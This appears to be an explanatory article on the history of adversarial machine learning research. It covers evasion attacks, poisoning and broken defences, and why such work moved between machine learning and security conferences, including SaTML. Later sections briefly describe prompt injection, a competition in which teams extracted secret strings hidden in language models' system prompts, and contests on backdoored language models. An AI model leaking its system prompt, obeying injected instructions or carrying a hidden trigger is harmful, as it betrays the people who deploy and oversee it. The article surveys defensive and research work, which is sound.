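# The Shift of Adversarial Machine Learning Research toward Security Conferences and SaTML

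## What is adversarial robustness research, and which conferences publish it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data, so anyone who can tamper with the data, during training or afterwards, can make them fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 preprints on the subject on arXiv from 2021 to July 2024.

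Much of this work concerns robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working when its inputs change. Adversarial robustness covers changes made by an attacker, while natural robustness covers changes that happen by chance, such as those caused by fog or a dirty camera lens.

### One image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption printed with the image in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record,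 and people see no difference between the two pictures.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The same mathematics shows, in one calculation, whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same small amount in its calculated direction and called this the fast gradient sign method.

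Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small changes to an input can fool a model by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of pixel values in a small colour photograph, and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by about a thousand times the average size of a weight, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

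### The norm-bounded setting

Researchers usually write the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an input x with correct label y, and a model with parameters θ and loss L, the attacker looks for the change d that solves:

**maximise L(θ, x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε**

Here ‖d‖ is the norm, or size, of the change d, and ε is a fixed limit. Any d within the limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the three norms in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit may change every pixel by up to ε.

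Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a general account of attack and defence on this formula. They wanted the permitted changes to capture images that look alike to a person, and used the ℓ∞ limit while noting that fuller notions of visual similarity still needed work. Their attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one, and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. To check whether the method was missing much worse examples, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse cases might exist.

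Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each of them within the limit. Researchers can rarely compute it exactly for large networks, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. A single team circumvented 13 of them using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

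The best-known defence that has held up is adversarial training. Throughout training, the trainer attacks the current version of the model, keeps the correct labels on the resulting adversarial examples, and adjusts the model to get more of them right. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer picks the θ that minimises the worst loss any permitted d can cause, averaged over the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simple version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Against their own stronger attack, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

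Training for natural robustness does not give the same protection. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same type of network on digits with random noise added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the change to each pixel so that the effects add up.

### What attackers do and what they know

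The panda example is an evasion attack, in which the attacker fools a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training, for instance by adding altered examples to the data. Researchers demonstrated this against spam filters in 2008. Privacy attacks extract information. An attacker might work out whether a particular person's medical record was in the training set, or reconstruct the model from its answers. Norm-bounded robustness concerns evasion, so a model that does well on it may still be easy to poison or may leak its training data.

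Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Black-box attackers are weaker, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. These attackers can also use adversarial examples made for another model, which frequently transfer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 64% against examples transferred from other models.

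A threat model states these assumptions about who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The norm-bounded formula is a partial threat model. It specifies a goal (high loss) and a capability (any change up to ε), but not who would want to do this or why they would keep to the limit.

### Conferences and how they choose papers

Computer science conferences peer-review full papers and publish them in their proceedings, and for many papers that is the final and most prestigious form. In most other sciences, a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. Speed is part of the reason for the difference. USENIX closed the first round of submissions for its 2027 security symposium on 25 August 2026 and promised decisions by 3 December, 100 days later. Conferences also help papers reach readers. NeurIPS (2026) added to its programme 88 papers that journals had already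 accepted, to give them "increased visibility".

Authors may not submit the same work to two conferences at once. USENIX treats this as dishonesty or fraud, and NDSS rejects double submissions outright. A researcher with a new attack on image classifiers must therefore decide whether machine learning researchers or security researchers will review it first, and write the paper for that audience.

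In peer review, other researchers in the field read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. At these conferences, the reviewers do not see the authors' names. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to its main track, or 24.5%. A conference's chairs can also reject a paper without full review, which is called desk rejection, because it breaks a rule or falls outside the conference's subject. Desk rejection matters here because deciding what falls outside the subject is partly a judgement about what counts as security.

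Some security conferences publish "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, in which researchers organise and test existing research instead of adding a new method. USENIX expects these papers to go further than a survey by analysing the approaches and finding the gaps. NDSS also accepts them, but ACM CCS excludes them in its 2026 *Call for Papers*. In NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* process, a separate committee reviews the code, data, models and other material behind a paper's results (its "artifacts") after acceptance, so that other researchers can more easily reproduce the results or build on them.

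The three general machine learning conferences that matter most for this subject are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Robustness is one of many topics they cover.

Security research has four main conferences, which *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls the "Top-4". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) is the flagship and has run since 1980. USENIX Security covers the security and privacy of computer systems and networks, from operating systems to online fraud. ACM CCS, the Conference on Computer and Communications Security, takes papers on "all real-world aspects" of the field and expects theorists to show that their results matter in practice. NDSS, the Network and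 Distributed System Security Symposium, is the most practical of the four and focuses on how people design and build secure systems.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is much younger and far narrower, taking work on the security, privacy and fairness of learning systems. Its first edition was scheduled for February 2023, with Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot as program committee chairs (UW ECE, 2022). Papernot is also a program chair of IEEE S&P for 2027. IEEE scheduled SaTML's fourth edition for Munich in March 2026.

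### Two readings of the same attack

Serban and colleagues found two reasons in the literature for studying adversarial examples: attackers might use them, and their existence shows that learning algorithms are not robust. Both reasons apply to the panda example, but they lead to rather different research.

If the panda example is read as a result about learning, it shows that a network with excellent test scores has learned something other than what a panda looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms" and compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing until someone looks in an unusual place. This argument doesn't require an attacker, or anyone who gains from the panda being labeled a gibbon. The small norm matters because a change that a person cannot see cannot alter the correct label. White-box access is a reasonable assumption,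 since the researchers are examining their own model.

The panda example seems weaker as evidence about security. An attacker would need both a reason to cause the error and the ability to do so. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a model is only one component of a larger system. Other software prepares the input, and further software or a human analyst may act on the output. Some inputs never reach the model; in network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known attack can take a separate route. Outsiders often cannot see the model, let alone compute its gradients. The limit ε may also have little relation to the limits on a real attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, even though the change is easy to see. In malware or network traffic, the altered file or message must still do its job, and methods borrowed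 from image research tend to produce examples that could not exist. Serban and colleagues add that writing down a threat model does not solve the problem, because the attacker in it is hypothetical and may not resemble any real one.

Many authors have treated adversarial examples both as a security problem and as evidence about what models learn. Mądry and colleagues open with autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection, and in the next paragraph observe that current models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". A preprint can include both arguments, but reviewers have to decide which one justifies publication, and that depends partly on the venue. USENIX describes its symposium as a "systems security venue", and NDSS may desk-reject a paper whose contributions lie mainly in AI or machine learning. A general machine learning conference can accept a result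 about learning algorithms that involves no plausible attacker, but an attack that gets past a preprocessing step and reveals nothing new about learning would probably be hard to publish at ICML. Researchers who move from one kind of conference to the other may therefore run different experiments, even if they began with the same attack.

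## How did this research reach security conferences before 2023?

Researchers had been studying attacks on machine learning for about ten years before Goodfellow and colleagues published their altered image of a panda. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017), two of its early contributors, date its beginning to 2004, with work on spam. They complain that newer papers date it to 2014, when adversarial examples in deep networks became widely known. Much of the work before 2014 came from people with security problems to solve, who published it at both machine learning and security conferences. Leaving that work out makes the subject seem to have begun at machine learning conferences in 2014 and moved to security conferences two years later.

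### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

By 2004 spammers had learned to defeat filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each word a score for how strongly it suggests spam and adds up the scores. A spammer whose message scores above the threshold looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below it, and makes no changes if they would cost more than a delivered message is worth. The designer can compute the same changes in advance and adjust the filter to account for them.

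In this model, the attacker is limited by money rather than by a norm bound, since a message altered too heavily no longer sells anything. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. They presented the paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, so the field's first landmark paper did not appear at a main security conference or a general machine learning one.

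Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley brought the subject to ASIACCS, an ACM security symposium, with *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). The paper classified attacks along three axes. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the finished system, which is roughly today's distinction between poisoning and evasion. The second is whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input that works. The third is whether the attack gets intrusions past the detector or causes so many errors that people switch it off. The paper also assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, justifying this as standard security practice, and described its proposed defences as speculative.

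The Berkeley group then attacked a real filter, SpamBayes, in a USENIX workshop paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). They found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which the filter learns to treat as signs of spam, so it filters out legitimate mail. The victim may then turn the filter off and see the advertisements it was blocking.

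Workshops gave researchers a regular place to present this work. NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted one on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. According to *SoK*, a survey of machine learning in security (Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad, 2016), the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) first met in 2008 alongside ACM CCS. An invited talk at AISec in 2010 became a paper there the next year, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which added privacy violations to the Berkeley classification. It also described a "boiling frog" attack on a detector of abnormal network traffic. The attacker adds slightly more junk traffic each week, and the detector, which is retrained weekly, gradually learns to treat it as normal. When the junk grew by 5% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks.

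Researchers at the four main security conferences mostly used machine learning as a tool. Jiang and colleagues reviewed those conferences' proceedings from 2008 to early 2016, along with KDD's and a selection of papers from elsewhere. In about three-quarters of the papers they counted, the attacker made no attempt to evade detection, and the attacker actively tried to poison or mislead the learning system in only two. Their survey covered defensive applications and left out privacy, so the count understates interest in attacks. Still, it suggests that before 2016 a specialist in attacking learning systems would have found more researchers with the same interest at AISec than at the conference that hosted it.

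In about fifteen months, one line of research moved from a security conference to a machine learning conference and back. At NDSS in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov presented a detector for malicious PDF files. According to Biggio and Roli, the most aggressive evasion the pair could devise fooled a nonlinear version of the detector on only 0.025% of malicious files, and the pair suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting it. Biggio's group then designed an attack for nonlinear models that followed the gradient, and it worked against both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. They published it in September 2013 at ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference. Šrndić and Laskov used the method to show that PDF detectors like their own were vulnerable, and presented the results at IEEE S&P in 2014. Their original detector had looked robust because it was tested against a weak attack, a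 mistake that defenders of image classifiers would repeat many times.

### Adversarial examples at ICLR

Within months, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google (2013) reached much the same attack for a different reason. They wanted to know what deep networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected the search to alter the background or the object's shape, and was surprised when the changes were almost invisible.

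Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise was far less harmful. Even when they added enough noise to make handwritten digits barely readable to a person, the network classified 51% of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial digits. Many adversarial examples also fooled a second network trained on entirely different images, so the errors were not specific to one training run. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2014 and did not describe an attacker.

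Goodfellow and colleagues presented the fast gradient sign method at ICLR in 2015. Szegedy's earlier search had required a slow optimisation for each image, but the new method needed so little computation that any deep learning group could produce thousands of adversarial examples to study or train on.

Biggio and Roli think this work's origin in the study of neural networks left a lasting misconception that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. Looking for the smallest change is right for measuring a network's sensitivity, but they argue that a security tester should assume an attacker will change the input as much as the limit allows to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. The tester should then measure how accuracy falls as that limit rises. They also complain that deep learning researchers independently rediscovered several older ideas, including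 attacking a substitute model when the real one is hidden.

### Image classifiers at IEEE security conferences

In 2016, attacks on image classifiers reached the IEEE security conferences, chiefly through Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, then both at Penn State. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) presented *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* at IEEE EuroS&P, the European counterpart of IEEE S&P. Their attack computed how each output of the network responds to each input pixel, and used this to choose which few pixels to change. On handwritten digits, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average.

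The paper used images typical of machine learning research but was organised as security work. It ranked four goals an attacker might have, from lowering the model's confidence to making it assign one particular label to one particular input. It also ranked five levels of attacker knowledge and explained some of them by analogy with code-breaking. For example, an attacker who can submit inputs and observe the outputs resembles one who can choose which messages to have encrypted.

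At IEEE S&P in the same year, the group proposed a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). They trained one network in the usual way, then used its output probabilities instead of the correct labels to train a second network of the same design. They hoped the second network would respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on the MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

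Carlini and Wagner broke the defence about two months after the symposium. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), they explained that distillation had mostly enlarged the scores that the network's final step converts into probabilities. When the scores are very large, the probabilities sit close to 0 or 1 and barely respond to small changes in the input. An attack that relies on gradients then gets almost no signal, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

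Carlini and Wagner's full paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), appeared at IEEE S&P in 2017. They built a new attack for each of the three common norms, and all three found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks. They also defeated distillation indirectly, by making examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and transferring them to the distilled network. This was close to the test that Biggio and Roli wanted. Carlini and Wagner released their code and asked anyone proposing a defence to test it against these attacks and to show that examples from an undefended model no longer transferred to the defended one.

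### Broken defences, 2017 to 2020

Few defences withstood testing. In a 2017 AISec paper, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples, usually by designing the attack to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Meanwhile, Mądry and colleagues took adversarial training to ICLR, which published their paper in 2018 along with several on other defences.

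Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of the defences that ICLR had just accepted. Seven, like distillation, hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some of these first passed the image through a step with no useful gradient, such as a coarse re-encoding of the pixels. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step forwards but substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Other defences changed the image or the network at random each time, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. They found no such fault in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which helps to explain why it became the standard defence.

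ICML published this work in 2018 and gave it a best paper award. Two security researchers and a colleague had written what was then the most influential criticism of defences. They submitted it to a machine learning conference, and it criticised papers that reviewers in that field had accepted.

After these failures, a high robust accuracy meant little to researchers unless a paper's authors had tried seriously to break their own defence. In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines with a checklist. They observed that others quickly showed most proposed defences to be wrong. Adaptive attacks became a normal part of evaluation, but defences still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, presented at NeurIPS, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented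 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose authors had tried to test them adaptively. The team had picked the 13 for their value as lessons, so the result gives no failure rate for defences in general.

Distillation passed review at IEEE S&P, as did the seven gradient-hiding defences at ICLR, so this record does not prove that security reviewers were better judges. Reviewers with a few weeks and no obligation to run code could hardly have found the faults in these defences, because finding them took new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) also questioned whether many such defences addressed any realistic threat.

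### Why security conferences, and was it a migration?

Authors rarely explain in print why they chose a conference, so their reasons must be inferred. Papernot and colleagues opened both papers by describing people who would profit from fooling a classifier, such as spammers, fraudsters and malware writers, and that motivation suits security reviewers. McDaniel and Wagner were established security researchers, so IEEE S&P was the obvious place for them to send strong work. Carlini and Wagner were also responding to a paper from the previous year's symposium, which gave them a ready audience there.

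But some research with a security motive appeared in machine learning venues. Biggio and Roli say that their group was studying how to evade detection in tasks such as spam and malware filtering. The biography in RAID 2025's *Full Program* (2025) lists the group's two best-known early papers at machine learning conferences, with the gradient attack at ECML-PKDD and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* at ICML in 2012. Nelson, who worked on the Berkeley spam research, co-authored the second. The Berkeley group also published an extended version of its classification, *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), in the journal *Machine Learning*.

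Set out by date, the landmarks alternate between the fields:

| Year | Work | Venue | Field of venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues, spam as a game | KDD | Data mining |
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, classification of attacks | ASIACCS | Security |
| 2008 | Nelson and colleagues, poisoning SpamBayes | USENIX workshop | Security |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues, overview of the field | AISec | Security |
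| 2012 | *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* | ICML | Machine learning |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues, gradient-based evasion | ECML-PKDD | Machine learning |
| 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples in deep networks | ICLR | Machine learning |
| 2015 | Goodfellow and colleagues, fast gradient sign method | ICLR | Machine learning |
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, attack on few pixels | IEEE EuroS&P | Security |
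| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, defensive distillation | IEEE S&P | Security |
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner, distillation broken | IEEE S&P | Security |
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | ICLR | Machine learning |
| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues, obfuscated gradients | ICML | Machine learning |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues, 13 defences broken | NeurIPS | Machine learning |

The papers of 2016 and 2017 brought a deep learning problem to the flagship security conference, but the main dispute over defences then continued at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and some of the same researchers led it. The research therefore did not simply move to security conferences before 2023. A list of famous papers does not show where most of the work was published, particularly in a field that already had over 1,000 papers when Carlini (2019) gave the talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine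 Learning*.

Workshops followed a similar course. The *Related Workshops* page of TSRML 2022, a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, lists eleven events on that and neighbouring subjects from 2017 to 2022. Ten were at machine learning, data-mining or computer vision conferences, and the other was AISec. TSRML's organisers came from machine learning and may have overlooked security events, but the list shows that machine learning conferences were still hosting work on security. AISec also continued, and held its nineteenth edition alongside CCS in November 2026.

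Biggio now sees the two decades as an arms race that nobody has won. In the abstract of his October 2025 keynote at RAID, a security conference, he wrote that "no bulletproof defense has emerged" and partly blamed slow progress on the lack of a systematic way to test models at scale.

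## Why was SaTML founded, and what does it publish?

By 2022, researchers who attacked and defended machine learning systems had their own workshops but no conference. On 20 May that year, Nicolas Papernot posted a call for papers for one, titled *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, to a machine learning mailing list. He wrote that the conference would study the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems in theory and practice, explore their robustness, and "aid in developing a unified, coherent scientific community" (Papernot, 2022). He chaired the program committee with Patrick McDaniel, with whom he had presented attacks on image classifiers at the IEEE security conferences in 2016.

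Four days later, IEEE's Technical Community on Security and Privacy (TCSP) listed SaTML as a newly sponsored conference in its slides for the *2022 TCSP Business Meeting* (2022). TCSP also oversees IEEE S&P and shares in its finances. SaTML is therefore institutionally part of the security community, though Papernot also advertised it to machine learning researchers.

### What was missing

The call did not criticise existing conferences or explain why the field needed another. The closest thing to an explanation is what the founders and others in the field wrote elsewhere.

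Less than two weeks after the call, McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues (2022) presented a poster, *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, at a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. The poster listed fragmented understanding among the challenges of securing machine learning. In *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, an article on the second edition, Wyllie (2024) quotes Papernot as saying that the community had started at workshops and at conferences in both fields, and "now has its own home". Wyllie was one of Papernot's students, and the article is a friendly account.

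The organisers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a workshop at ICLR in 2020, had been blunter. They complained that much of the research concentrated on problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to the threats facing real systems. They welcomed unconventional ideas, even ones whose early results fell short of established methods. This suggests a weakness in ordinary peer review. A reviewer can easily compare two defences by their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a first attempt at a messier problem has no such score and may look poor beside them.

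The workshop's organisers also had an intellectual reason for bringing the communities together, arguing that many problems in these fields concern the instability of models. This instability appears as memorised training data in privacy research, adversarial examples in security, and bias in fairness research.

Some papers at the first SaTML crossed these boundaries. One showed how an attacker can exploit a model's fairness to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes more accurately. Another examined SISA, a method for deleting someone's data from a trained model without retraining all of it, and found that it hurts performance on classes with few examples. Reviewing either paper well requires knowledge of two subjects, which a committee covering both is more likely to have.

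### Four editions

The first SaTML was held in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. The second was in Toronto in April 2024 and the third in Copenhagen in April 2025, according to the page *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The fourth was in Munich in March 2026.

IEEE TCSP, which sponsors SaTML, published figures for the conference's first two editions in the slides for its *2023 TCSP Business Meeting* (2023) and *2025 TCSP Business Meeting* (2025). The table shows them alongside figures for three other conferences that TCSP sponsors, including the Computer Security Foundations Symposium (CSF).

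| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2023 | 152 | 40 | 26% | 140 |
| SaTML 2024 | 158 | 34 | 22% | 163 |
| CSF 2024 | 205 | 45 | 22% | 165 |
| IEEE EuroS&P 2024 | 208 | 45 | 22% | 358 |
| IEEE S&P 2024, attendance with workshops | 1,463 | 261 | 18% | 746 |

SaTML was about as well attended as CSF, a specialist meeting, and published roughly one-eighth as many papers as IEEE S&P. The attendance figures are approximate. IEEE TCSP reported 200 attendees at the Toronto edition in its *2024 TCSP Business Meeting* (2024), but lowered the number to 163 a year later.

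SaTML also grew slowly at first. Submissions rose by 4% between its first two editions, while submissions to IEEE S&P rose by 28%, from 1,147 to 1,463. IEEE S&P covers all kinds of security research, so its growth cannot be attributed to machine learning alone.

SaTML may have grown a good deal since 2024. According to its *Program* for Munich, all accepted submissions would have posters, numbered from 1 to 123. If each number stands for one paper, SaTML accepted more than three times as many papers as in 2024, but the numbering may have gaps. The first of the three days had 21 talks, so the whole conference would have about 60 at that rate.

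### Three kinds of paper and a competition

SaTML takes research papers, SoK papers and position papers. Research papers have up to 12 pages of body text and must present new work, evidence or ideas. SoK papers have the same limit, and may propose a new taxonomy or use strong evidence to support or challenge a long-held belief among researchers.

Position papers argue for a view, and may be as short as five pages. In his call for papers, Papernot invited opinions on matters of broad interest, "typically, but not exclusively, of a nontechnical nature", and promised not to avoid controversy. One example is the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues on how real attackers behave, which appeared at the first SaTML. Position papers let researchers criticise their field's assumptions without also inventing an attack or a defence. On the first day in Munich, two of the 21 papers were position papers and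 two were SoKs. For one of the position papers, Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed organisations, software suppliers and researchers about federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. They concluded that existing research does not capture the obstacles organisations face, including questions of incentives and trust.

The conference also runs competitions. Outside organisers propose a task and supply the data or the system to attack, and the results are presented at the conference. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes the best documented of these. The organisers hid a secret string in a language model's system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a user's messages. In the first phase, teams built defences to stop the model from revealing the secret. In the second,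 they tried to extract the secrets that other teams were protecting, and every defence failed at least once.

Rivals tested the defences in the competition and had a reason to break them, whereas the designers of many failed image defences had tested their own work.

SaTML's *Competitions* page for 2026 lists four events:

- In a contest funded by the European Space Agency, entrants looked for manipulated summaries of texts about space, and for hidden triggers in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry.
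- Anti-BAD asked for ways to remove backdoors from language models without access to the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.
- In AgentCTF, AI agents attacked and defended systems modelled on publicly catalogued software flaws.
- PET-ARENA invited privacy attacks on a database that answers only aggregate queries, such as totals and averages.

### How SaTML reviewed papers in 2026

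SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives a timetable with the same phases as the previous year's. SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* contains the full rules for that previous year.

Authors had to submit by 24 September 2025. If another conference had rejected the paper, the 2025 rules required them to attach the most recent reviews and explain how they had responded. This discourages authors from resubmitting a flawed paper unchanged in the hope of getting more favorable reviewers.

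Two reviewers then read each paper. If the chairs saw no path to acceptance, they rejected the paper at that point, and its authors learned of the decision by 29 October, five weeks after the deadline. The remaining papers went to additional reviewers.

From 19 November to 3 December, authors and reviewers exchanged anonymous messages. Authors could correct factual errors in the reviews, answer questions, revise the paper, and add new results if these helped to settle an open question. Two weeks may be long enough to test a defence against an attack that a reviewer suggests and report the result. The rules for IEEE S&P 2027 are stricter. Its committee judges the paper as submitted, and authors may add only material that reviewers have explicitly requested.

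Decisions followed on 10 December, 77 days after the deadline. Under the 2025 rules, the committee could accept a paper outright, accept it subject to small changes supervised by a committee member, or reject it. It could also invite a limited number of authors to make major revisions, which the same reviewers would assess.

### What it publishes

The next table sorts the 40 papers of 2023 and the 21 presented on the first day of the 2026 edition by main subject, counting each paper once. The sorting is based on titles in the IEEE (2023) proceedings for 2023, with session headings used where the titles were unclear, and on abstracts for 2026. Privacy includes data deletion and model theft, and verification means mathematical proof that a model withstands a given range of changes. The last row counts papers on language models and similar generative systems, which also appear in one of the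 rows above.

| Main subject | 2023, all 40 papers | 2026, first day, 21 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or malicious inputs to a trained model | 9 | 6 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Verification of robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Fairness and responsible use | 5 | 1 |
| Explanation and interpretability | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |
| *Language models, under any subject* | *0* | *6* |

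Besides evasion, the first row includes natural robustness and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model will read.

In 2023, privacy was the largest subject, with over a third of the papers. Seventeen papers covered evasion, poisoning or verification, and nine covered fairness, responsible use or explanation. One of those nine modelled how wealth passes between generations, a subject far from what security conferences usually publish. According to Wyllie, most of the work on attacks and defences at the second edition was presented on the last of its three days. The earlier days included a keynote on auditing algorithms and a session on forensic analysis, which traces why a model produced a particular output.

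The 2026 column warrants more caution because conferences group related papers, so one day may not resemble the others. The low count for privacy could easily be due to scheduling. Malware, for example, came up on the last day, when researchers presented a paper on assembling reliable datasets for testing Android malware detectors (BIFOLD, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, 2026).

The increase in papers on language models is harder to attribute to scheduling. No title in 2023 mentioned them, while six of the 21 papers in 2026 were about them. But submissions to the first edition were due by 1 September 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison shows that researchers turned their attention to a new kind of system, as they did at other conferences, but it does not show that work on language models moved to SaTML from elsewhere.

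Researchers still work on norm-bounded robustness. On the same day in Munich, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang presented a more efficient form of adversarial training, a defence whose best versions use a great deal of extra unlabelled data. They used a much smaller set that concentrates on examples near the model's decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the label. They balanced these with examples from further away, so that the model would not fit the boundary cases too closely. They reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data. Maleki and colleagues built a verification system that first tries a fast method of proving that no permitted change can alter the label, and moves on to slower methods only if the fast one fails. This cut running time by up to about 90%.

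Other papers started from a particular attacker. Frankart and colleagues studied fraud detectors for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. To change the numbers a detector uses, a fraudster has to make valid transactions, which cost money. Against one type of detector, attacks with only two or three such transactions succeeded 78.4% of the time. SaTML accepted both kinds of paper, so a paper does not seem to need a realistic attacker to be published there.

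### Influence on IEEE S&P

SaTML's clearest influence on an older conference concerns the use of AI in writing papers. In its call for the 2027 symposium, IEEE S&P credits SaTML 2026 as the basis for its policy. Authors may use generative AI, but they must disclose and justify the use when they register the paper. If they do not, the chairs can reject the paper without review and ban its authors for more than a year. SaTML had itself adapted its 2025 rule on language models from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. SaTML's influence here is administrative, and is little evidence of how IEEE S&P judges research on robustness.

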